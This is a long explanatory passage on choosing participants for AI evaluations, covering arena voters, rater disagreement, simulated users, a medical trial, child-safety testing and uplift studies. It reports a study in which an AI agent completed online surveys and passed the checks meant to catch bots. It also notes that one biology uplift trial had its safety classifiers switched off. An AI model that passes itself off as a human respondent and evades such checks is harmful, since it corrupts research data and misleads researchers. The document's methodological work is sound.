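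Much less is known about the voters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's own paper, counted more than 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77 per cent of conversations in English and 5 per cent in Chinese. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) criticises the lack of control over voters' demographics and education. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the public voting log from May 2023 to August 2024, which identifies voters by a code derived from their network address. The log contains 491,867 codes, and the most active 1 per cent account for 22 per cent of the votes in the study. The codes only approximate individual voters, because a family may share one and someone who votes at home and at work may have two.

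Kirk and colleagues applied the ranking method from their PRISM study to Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly higher in Arena than among PRISM's participants, and the small open model Zephyr 7B ranked lower. The prompts differed as well as the voters, because Arena's users tend to ask for help with code and other tasks, while PRISM's participants often discussed religion or abortion. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that self-selected voters distort the ranking.

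Chen and colleagues also found that voters' standards change. When the same two fixed model versions were compared over time, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose among voters they could follow over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. During 2024, however, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often as before.

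This suggests that people who are used to good AI judge a given answer more harshly, while their comparisons between two answers stay fairly stable. If so, the health service should not read a fall in satisfaction over a year as proof that its chatbot has got worse. It should also record how much experience its participants have with AI.

### How large are the group differences?

Individuals within a group often differ more than the groups do. By a rough calculation from STAR's hate speech results, group membership would explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings if members and outsiders had each given half of them. Raters would then have judged that the model broke the rule 45.5 per cent of the time, and the variance of these yes-or-no ratings would be 0.455 × 0.545, or about 0.248. Each group's average lies 4.5 points from the overall average, which contributes 0.045², or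 about 0.002. The rest of the variation comes from differences between conversations, differences between individuals, and carelessness.

It matters who the raters are, because a large sample does not make up for a missing group. If only outsiders had rated the conversations, the estimate would have been nine points lower than the one from members of the targeted group, however many outsiders took part. Group membership only weakly predicts how one person will rate one conversation, but it can still shift the overall rate by about a fifth.

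Evaluators can check whether a gap between groups is more than chance by shuffling the group labels among participants many times and recalculating the gap each time. If the shuffled groups often differ as much as the real ones, the data aren't good evidence of a real difference between the groups.

### When is disagreement noise?

Disagreement between raters is informative if it would persist once they paid attention and understood the task; otherwise it is noise. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate them. They looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label or worked suspiciously fast, for example in less than half the median time of two minutes.

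Public votes are harder to check. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes voters who don't care, voters who want to push a particular model up the ranking, and voters who pick arbitrarily because both answers are about equally good. A vote from someone who doesn't care often looks exactly like an honest voter's arbitrary choice. The paper suggests comparing each user's overall voting pattern with other users' and asking voters to give a reason.

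Excluding raters who disagree with the majority is risky when they are judging offence or harm, because it will also remove a minority with good reasons to disagree. It is safer to exclude raters who answer too quickly or give the same answer every time. Evaluators can also show raters a few conversations twice in the same session, since a rater who contradicts herself ten minutes later was probably guessing.

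Raters' written reasons help with disagreements that come from the instructions. In STAR, some raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and others about who was to blame when a tester had tricked the model. Adding more raters would not have settled either question, because the company has to decide what its rule means and then tell the raters.

### How the rule for combining ratings can change the winner

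After removing the careless ratings, the evaluators have to combine the rest. Suppose the health service tests two versions of its chatbot on 80 speakers of the majority language and 20 speakers of a minority language, the same proportions as among its users. Everyone scores both versions out of ten and, for simplicity, everyone in a language group gives the same scores.

| | Version A | Version B | Ahead |
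|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 80 majority-language speakers | 8 | 7 | A |
| Score from 20 minority-language speakers | 4 | 6 | B |
| **Majority vote** | 80 votes | 20 votes | A |
| **Average, groups weighted by share of users** | 7.2 | 6.8 | A |
| **Average, both groups weighted equally** | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |
| **Score in the worst-off group** | 4 | 6 | B |

A majority vote counts every user equally but ignores how strongly they feel. If the minority-language speakers gave version A a 1 instead of a 4, version A would still win the vote by 80 to 20, but its average score, weighted by share of users, would drop to 6.6, below version B's.

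Weighting both groups equally protects the smaller one, but counts each of its members four times as much as each member of the larger group. It also makes the result depend on how the evaluators define the groups. If they split the minority-language speakers into two groups by dialect, those speakers' share of the total weight rises from a half to two thirds.

Judging a system by its worst-off group makes most sense when the harm is serious, since a small convenience for most patients can hardly make up for dangerous advice to a few. But groups with few participants can produce extreme scores by chance. Suppose a chatbot satisfies exactly 80 per cent of people in each of ten groups, and the evaluators test 20 people per group. The lowest of the ten results will on average be about 66 per cent, and the evaluators may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. They therefore need to test enough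 people in every group, which usually means oversampling the smaller ones.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule between these extremes. The evaluators start from the groups' actual shares and decide how much of the total weight could plausibly shift between groups. They then choose the option that does best under the least favourable shift within that limit. The rule gives the pooled result if they allow no shift, and fully protects the worst-off group if they set no limit. On LMArena's votes, allowing larger shifts improved results for the worst-off language groups and made them modestly worse for the best-off ones.

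The method produces a lottery (a probability for each model) instead of a ranking, partly because a ranking may not exist. In an invented example in the same paper, Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each time by 80 to 20 per cent. For LMArena, pooling the votes produced a single winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas fully protecting the worst-off group spread the probability over four models.

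A health service could hardly assign chatbots to its patients at random. But if it has kept separate results for each group, it may not need to choose one version for everyone. It could offer version A in the majority language and version B in the minority language, which would raise the average score to 7.6, higher than with either version alone.

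## Can simulated or acted users stand in for real ones?

Finding the right participants is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use substitutes. They test the model alone, prompt another language model to play the user, or pay adults to write as if they were teenagers. These substitutes can reveal some problems, but evidence so far suggests they poorly predict how people will fare with a system.

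### A medical trial with 1,298 people

The clearest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The trial tested whether language models help people in the UK decide what to do about symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student's sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults through Prolific, aiming for a sample that resembled the UK population, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used one model each (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything they would use at home, usually an internet search or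 their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also put the scenarios directly to the three models. Finally, they repeated the experiment with a language model in the patient's role.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
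| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the models did so about a third of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. A health service that had tested only the models would therefore have overestimated how well its patients would do. Multiple-choice questions were no better as a guide, since models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions where their users scored below 20%.

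The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users had given only part of the necessary information in their first message, though seven of the 16 mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

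The second loss came between the conversation and the user's decision. Models mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as their users then named one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 39 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. For the health service, this suggests changing how the chatbot handles the conversation more than improving its medical knowledge. The chatbot should ask about symptoms that patients don't think to mention, as a doctor would, and make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

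The trial has two limits. First, it ran from August to October 2024, and its models are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users will too. Second, the participants were acting out symptoms they did not have. Someone in real pain may describe it more accurately, or may panic and forget much of it. The comparison with simulated patients is still fair, because both worked from the same scenarios.

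### Simulated participants

The simulated patients in the trial did too well and were too much alike. Each of the ten scenarios ran ten times with each of the three models. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be easy for real people, and there was no such relationship for naming conditions.

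The case for simulated participants is that they cost little, are available at any time and can't be harmed. A language model can play a suicidal user a thousand times without anyone suffering. Whether it behaves enough like a real suicidal user has to be tested, and even the most favourable recent results are mixed.

Some of these results come from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people from Prolific play the customers instead, and compared them with 31 simulators. Their index of how closely a simulator matches people runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeds, and one for how customers rate it. For each feature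 of behaviour, they double the smaller of the human and simulator values and divide by the sum of both. If people were polite in 20 per cent of their messages and a simulator in 60 per cent, the score would be 2 × 20 / (20 + 60), or 50 per cent.

The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. On the agent's success rate, the best simulator came much closer, differing from people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. But Zhou and colleagues could identify that simulator only because they had the human results, which evaluators who want to avoid a human study won't have. The most capable models were not reliably the best simulators either.

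The simulators' behaviour was much less lifelike. They tended to give all the necessary details at once, seldom showed frustration, and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. The simulators also overrated the agent. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18 per cent of the scale. A health chatbot tested on such users would rarely encounter a patient who forgets to mention a symptom, such as a numb arm, and then gets angry.

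*HumanStudy-Bench* asks whether simulated participants lead researchers to the same conclusions as people. It runs ten models through its 12 older experiments, whose effects are well established, and calculates an agreement score for each statistical test. In its simplest form, the score is

agreement = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

Here π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data. If an effect is 99 per cent likely given the human data and 20 per cent likely given the simulated data, the agreement is about 0.21.

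The best combination of model and instructions reached an average of 0.53 out of 1, and the mean across single models was about 0.40. Telling a model the age, gender and occupation of the person it should play improved agreement for nine of the ten models. Simulated participants reproduced some effects closely but missed others almost completely, and nobody could have known in advance which ones they would miss. They were also bad at showing which effects are large, as the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes never exceeded 0.31. An evaluator who tries five wordings of a safety warning on simulated participants therefore can't rely on them to pick the wording that would help people most.

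Simulated participants also represent some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed, so that its simulated success rate was 50 per cent. With white Americans who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time. With Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, it succeeded only 39.4 per cent of the time, and with those aged 55 and over 33.4 per cent, although there were just 22 of them. Differences between the countries were small enough to be due to chance. A company that tested the agent only on simulated customers would not have found that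 it served Black speakers of African American Vernacular English so much worse.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67 to 76 per cent.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) explain why such problems may be hard to avoid. They argue that online text rarely reveals who wrote it, so a model playing a blind woman may answer as sighted people imagine she would. Training also favours likely answers, so a hundred simulated blind women will resemble one another more than a hundred real ones do. Unusual answers are often the valuable ones for an evaluator looking for the problems of a small group.

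Simulated participants are most useful before a study with people. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) proposes a procedure for simulated user testing and recommends it for early design decisions, not as a replacement for human studies. The health service could run a few hundred simulated patients through its chatbot to check that the software works, the instructions make sense, and the chatbot responds acceptably when a user suddenly mentions suicide.

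If the chatbot fails even with these cooperative users, the team should find out why, though real patients might still manage. In the tests by Seshadri and colleagues, American participants succeeded in 31 per cent of their attempts at tasks where simulated customers had always failed. Part of that gap is probably chance, because the researchers had classified each task from only five simulated runs. If the chatbot passes, the health service has learned much less, because it still doesn't know how often patients will misunderstand the advice, which of two versions they will cope with better, or whether one group of patients is at greater risk.

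### When a chatbot answers the survey

Evaluators who pay for real participants may get simulated ones without knowing it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. Its answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's, and it passed the checks researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

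This shows such fraud is possible, but not how common it is. Prolific has since developed a tool that looks for text a human probably didn't write, and funded a study that used it to check responses from 13 survey companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies. At the thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk, it flagged around 16 per cent of 400 responses. Most of the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so the researchers suspect old-fashioned scripted bots. The chatbots they tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

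In a trial run, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. By the rule of three, it could miss up to about 2.4 per cent of surveys completed by such agents and wrongly flag the same share of those completed by people. The trial covered only four commercial assistants and an agent that Prolific had built, so it gives little assurance about agents designed to evade the tool. Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks.

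For now, AI agents probably spoil far fewer surveys than people do by, for instance, lying about their age to qualify or pasting in a chatbot's answers. But undetected agents would be particularly misleading in an AI evaluation, because they would make the system look better. Suppose real users of a health chatbot name a relevant condition 34 per cent of the time and AI agents 61 per cent, roughly as in the medical trial. The measured rate would hardly change if 1 per cent of participants were agents, but it would rise to 38 per cent if 16 per cent were. The health service can reduce this risk by inviting patients from its own records and holding some sessions in person.

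### Children and people in crisis

Some people are hard to recruit for good reasons. No responsible evaluator would ask a suicidal fifteen-year-old to try a chatbot to see whether it makes things worse. But teenagers use chatbots anyway. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* cites a report by the British organisation Internet Matters, in which 64 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 had used one. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58 per cent said they used chatbots despite a minimum age of 13. Leaving children out of a study protects them from its risks, but they still use chatbots at home, where nobody is watching for harm. Evaluators have tried to get around this conflict in at least three ways.

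In June 2026 WIRED reported that adults had posed as children to test chatbots for a Meta project known internally as "Cannes". Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini* summarises the report. Hundreds of workers at Covalen, a Meta contractor, created accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI with false ages under 18. They sent messages and images about suicide, eating disorders, sex and drugs, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. In one round in August 2025 they sent more than 45,000 prompts. Meta called this responsible, standard practice and denied using competitors' replies to train its models. The documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with the results.

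Adults posing as children can reveal real faults in a chatbot. If it tells an adult posing as a thirteen-year-old how to hide an eating disorder from her parents, it might well tell a real thirteen-year-old the same. But the prompts reflect what adults think children write. For example, one contractor posing as a high school student asked where to "get a cocaine". An adult actor also can't show how a child would understand the reply or what she would do next. Isolated prompts also miss harm that builds up slowly. The Decoder mentions a 14-year-old who took his own life after forming an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot over months.

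The project also created problems for its workers beyond exposure to distressing material. According to Mint, some feared that a chatbot might respond with sexual material involving minors, which they would then have created or stored. None of the three companies had agreed to the tests, and Character.AI said the tests violated its terms of service. An evaluator who tests her own company's chatbot, or has the developer's written permission, avoids the problem of unauthorized testing, but she could still end up creating or storing such material.

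OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the chatbot's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

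The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. Chance alone could produce much of that agreement. Two people labelling responses at random would agree 50 per cent of the time if each called half of them desirable, and 68 per cent of the time if each called 80 per cent desirable (0.8² + 0.2²). OpenAI doesn't give the share that the clinicians found desirable, so readers can't tell how far the agreement exceeds chance. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, since psychiatrists also disagree about how to talk to patients.

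Clinicians know far more than crowdworkers about what tends to help a person in distress. But clinicians judge only the text of a reply, and the medical trial showed how much can go wrong between a good reply and a user's decision. A clinician may approve a crisis-line recommendation that a real user would skip because she has already read it ten times. Reviewers who see only single responses can also miss a gradual decline. In a separate post on recognising context, OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

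Logs of real conversations record real users rather than simulated or acted ones. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intentions. It also estimated that its update had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its own standards in such conversations.

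Rare conditions are hard to count, as OpenAI points out. Suppose 1,000 of the health chatbot's million users are in crisis, and a program detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are in crisis and 4,995 who are not, so about 85 per cent of its alarms will be false. It will also miss users who hide their distress. The logs end when the user closes the window, so they can't show whether she then called a friend or harmed herself, and often they don't show her true age. They exist only once the chatbot is in use, when harm may already have happened. Outsiders usually can't check the results, because the company alone holds the logs and decides what counts as a good response.

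### What a study with young people would require

A study with real teenagers could answer some of these questions, but it should come only after the chatbot has passed tests with simulated users, adult actors and clinicians. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar progression for medical chatbots, starting with invented scenarios and moving to increasingly realistic conditions once the models do well.

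The first sessions could deal with homework, sleep or an argument with a friend. The researchers would watch how the teenagers phrase their questions, whether they believe the answers, and whom else they would ask. The researchers wouldn't need to provoke a crisis, but they would have to be ready for one. A clinician should follow each conversation live and be able to stop it, and someone should contact the teenager again a few days later. The researchers also have to tell the teenager beforehand what they will keep confidential and what they must pass on, such as a mention of abuse.

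Getting permission is an ethical requirement, and children have their own legal rules, but it also biases the sample. If parents have to agree, the study will mostly miss children who use chatbots secretly, and they may be the ones who most need someone to talk to. If parents can read the transcripts, the teenagers who take part will be less honest. Researchers could let parents approve the study without seeing the conversations, and recruit through schools and youth services as well as online. They should also report how many families refused.

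For people in acute crisis, even this design would be too risky. Researchers can instead invite people who have recovered to go through their old conversations and explain what helped, what they ignored and what made things worse. They can provide information that clinicians and logs cannot, although their memories may be unreliable. The interviews also leave out anyone who died or is still too ill to take part, so they will tend to make the chatbot look safer than it is.

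## How should experts and stand-ins for malicious users be chosen?

Children and people in crisis are hard to recruit because a study could harm them. Malicious users such as terrorists won't volunteer, and experts such as lawyers and surgeons charge more than most research budgets allow. Evaluators face the last two problems mostly in uplift studies, which test whether an AI system helps people do something dangerous or do ordinary work better.

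### Whom an uplift study is about

In an uplift study, researchers give participants a task and randomly choose who can use the AI system. The control group can't use it but can usually search the internet. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, and it can be negative. Because the groups were assigned randomly, researchers can attribute a large enough difference to the AI. But random assignment doesn't make the participants resemble people outside the study.

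The medical trial with 1,298 people was unusual among uplift studies because its target population was the public. A company that wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur build a weapon has to learn about amateurs who might try, and a law firm has to learn about its own lawyers. A representative sample of a country's adults would include hardly anyone from either group.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Seven of the studies looked at worst-case misuse. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Most of the researchers had used convenience samples, recruiting through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

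A sample of 110 is small for this purpose. If about half of the participants in each group of 55 succeed, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 19 percentage points, so the study could easily miss an uplift of 15 points.

The interviews have their own sampling problems. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, and 16 agreed to talk. Of those 16, 13 were men, 14 worked at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. Companies run many of the most important studies, so the interviews probably reflect academic practice more than company practice.

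### Stand-ins for people nobody can recruit

Researchers who study misuse recruit students, professionals or specialists in place of attackers. Paskov and colleagues point out that these stand-ins have different motives, incentives and constraints from real attackers. To choose them well, researchers first need to describe the attacker they are worried about, including whether it is one person or a group, what they already know, and how much time and money they have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that every report name the type of attacker the test relates to.

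The stand-ins should resemble that attacker in any characteristic that could change the effect of AI access. Prior knowledge almost certainly matters, and so do persistence and skill with AI. Age and home region may matter much less. As McCaslin and colleagues concede, nobody fully understands yet which characteristics influence uplift, so it makes sense to record several, such as education, subject knowledge, experience with AI and results on reasoning tests. Researchers can then at least check whether the effect varied with any of them.

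The people who are easiest to find can be poor stand-ins for malicious users. An AI company's employees are more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with a security clearance may know far more about the subject. Colleagues may also help one another when the study is meant to measure what each can do alone. It isn't clear whether testing these people would overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps attackers. A specialist may gain little from AI because she can already do most of the task, or she may gain a lot because she notices when its answers are wrong.

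Motivation is probably the hardest characteristic to imitate. Researchers can pay a decent hourly rate and add bonuses for reaching milestones, which makes people try harder but also gives the control group a reason to cheat by asking a chatbot at home. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested handing out restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and offering an "amnesty" at the end. Participants can then admit to breaking the rules without losing money, and researchers can exclude their data.

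Professionals can be expensive to recruit, so one interviewee studied AI in legal work with law students instead of practising lawyers. Students may be adequate stand-ins for junior lawyers who search for precedents, but they can't show how much AI helps a lawyer with twenty years of experience advise a client. Another interviewee recommended studying workplaces as they gradually introduce new software. If a firm gives an AI tool to one office at a time, researchers can compare offices that have it with offices still waiting, and the participants are the people the study is about. This works only if the order depends on something unrelated to the offices' interest in the tool, such as server capacity. If the keenest offices go first, the effects of their enthusiasm will look like effects of the tool.

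Researchers can't study misuse by gradually releasing an AI system that gives weapons advice to real terrorists, so misuse studies will continue to need stand-ins. One interviewee proposed asking subject experts, decision-makers and affected communities, before a study begins, how well its tasks represent the real activity and recording what they think a given result would imply. Researchers could also ask them how well the participants represent real malicious users. A company would then find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming afterwards that the sample was unsuitable.

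### Skill with AI

Two people with the same education can get very different help from the same model. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Uplift studies therefore need participants whose AI literacy, meaning skill in using AI systems, matches that of the malicious users they stand in for.

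Suppose a model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points among newcomers and by 25 points among experienced users. In a sample of 80 per cent newcomers and 20 per cent experienced users, the average uplift will be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points. If two years later 80 per cent of the people concerned are experienced users, the uplift will be 21 points, although the model hasn't changed.

To deal with this, researchers can measure people's skill and admit only those at the level they want to study. They can sort participants by experience and randomise within each level, so that neither group ends up with most of the practised users. They can also adjust for skill in the analysis, or train participants beforehand. Both groups should get the training, because a course for the AI group alone might teach its members something about the subject and exaggerate the uplift.

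The choice of participants depends on whether an evaluation is meant to measure how well users do with a model today or how well they would do after a few more years of practice. One interviewee complained that people often confuse the two. To measure how well users do today, evaluators can use a sample with today's mix of skills. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights also needs to know how well users would do in later years, because it can't take the weights back, so it should test people who are already very good at using AI.

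### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that a malicious person might need. In the summer of 2025, 153 people spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on five tasks without guidance from staff. They were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent).

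These figures leave open whether the models made a difference. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of such beginners succeed without models, the data are compatible with about 1.6 to 17 per cent succeeding with them.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. People were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with language models as without, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of language models could therefore have been anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Participants with language models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

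The choice of participants partly explains this uncertainty. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. The beginners found the work much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Beginners were the right people for the question, but a larger pilot study might have shown that too few of them would finish. The researchers could then have recruited more people, allowed more time or chosen partial progress as the main outcome.

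The trial is better evidence about science students with a free summer than about older, self-taught people with a grudge, because of who took part. Hong and colleagues advertised at universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events around Boston. Participants had to be adults with adequate English and at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and they had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week. Of those who took part, 81 per cent were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, although they had little laboratory experience, and about another third came from other sciences, engineering or mathematics.

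The researchers found no evidence that the models' effect depended on participants' reasoning ability or earlier experience with biology or language models. But they could check this for only one task, and a trial of this size can detect only large differences.

The participants used the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, switched off, so in that respect the trial was closer to a worst case than ordinary use would be. Two newer models were added during the trial, on 7 August and on 18 August, four days before it ended. The result therefore covers a changing set of models, all now more than a year old. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, which might have helped them find out what had gone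 wrong. More practised users might have done better, although participants who used the models more did not do significantly better on the one task for which the researchers checked this.

The participants' motives also differed greatly from an attacker's. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and they were not allowed to read up on the tasks at home. An attacker could study every night, work with accomplices and keep trying for years, but would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided. We can therefore infer little about an attacker's chances from the success rates of 5 and 7 per cent. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

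In a post on the trial's use for policy, written for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, one of the trial's authors notes that it directly covered only one danger, a novice gaining practical laboratory skills. Teams of experts working on something new would be harder to recruit, and their success harder to define. The author still considers the result very informative, because it surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. That seems fair for the models of 2025. For today's models, the trial is more useful as a baseline for later studies, because it recorded how often beginners succeed without AI. Such studies won't be frequent, since this one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

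### Developers who won't work without AI

METR has twice studied how much AI speeds up the work of expert software developers. For the first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

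Earlier experiments had found the opposite. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked recruited developers to write a small web server, and those with an AI assistant finished 55.8 per cent faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that 96 Google engineers completed a complex task about 21 per cent faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. All three results could be correct, since someone who has worked on a project for five years may gain less from an AI's suggestions than someone doing an unfamiliar exercise. The experiments also used different tools, and Paradis and colleagues caution that their figure may not hold for other tools or later years.

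METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI (METR, 2026). Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said in surveys that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people too.

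Returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit.

Even when tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, the estimated time saving can be distorted if participants refuse to submit some of them. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, each of which would take her an hour without AI. AI would save 10 per cent of the time on 60 of them and 60 per cent on the other 40, so her average saving would be 30 per cent. If she holds back 30 of those 40 tasks because she dreads having to do them without AI, the average saving among the 70 she submits is (60 × 10 + 10 × 60) / 70, or about 17 per cent.

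Random assignment makes the 17 per cent estimate unbiased, and more tasks chosen in the same way would make it more precise. But the estimate covers only the tasks the developer was willing to do without AI, and it is little more than half of the true figure for her work as a whole. Estimates are also too low when the developers who benefit most refuse to take part. Weighting can't correct this, because nobody recorded how long the missing tasks took.

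Bias can also arise after tasks are assigned. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers give up on the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks completed without AI will be easier on average, and AI will look less useful than it is. The estimate is then wrong even for the tasks that developers submitted, because the two sets of completed tasks are no longer comparable.

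METR is considering paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, which would probably lead fewer developers to refuse to take part. It could also set fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the results would no longer show how AI affects their own work. A third option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but probably make more of them refuse to take part.

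Whichever design researchers choose, they should record who declined and why, and ask those people how much they expected AI to help. Their answers would be a poor measure of the true benefit, given how wrong the developers in the first trial were, but would still show whether the people who declined were more enthusiastic about AI than those who stayed.

### Experts as judges

Experts also grade AI systems' answers, as clinicians did for OpenAI's conversations about mental health. Evaluators usually choose these experts by their credentials, but a medical degree doesn't show that someone judges answers as most doctors would.

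Suppose the health service asks twelve heart specialists from one teaching hospital to mark its chatbot's advice. They are highly qualified, but they mostly see seriously ill patients, so they may approve when the chatbot sends someone with mild chest pain to hospital. A family doctor, who sees many patients with harmless chest pain, might call the same advice excessive. Recruiting twelve doctors from twelve countries would give the panel more variety, but one doctor can't represent a country's medical profession.

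The choice of experts depends on what the service plans to claim. A representative sample of family doctors in the region can show whether most of them would approve of the advice. Judging whether the advice is medically correct requires people who know the evidence on each complaint, and a vote among average doctors would be a poor substitute.

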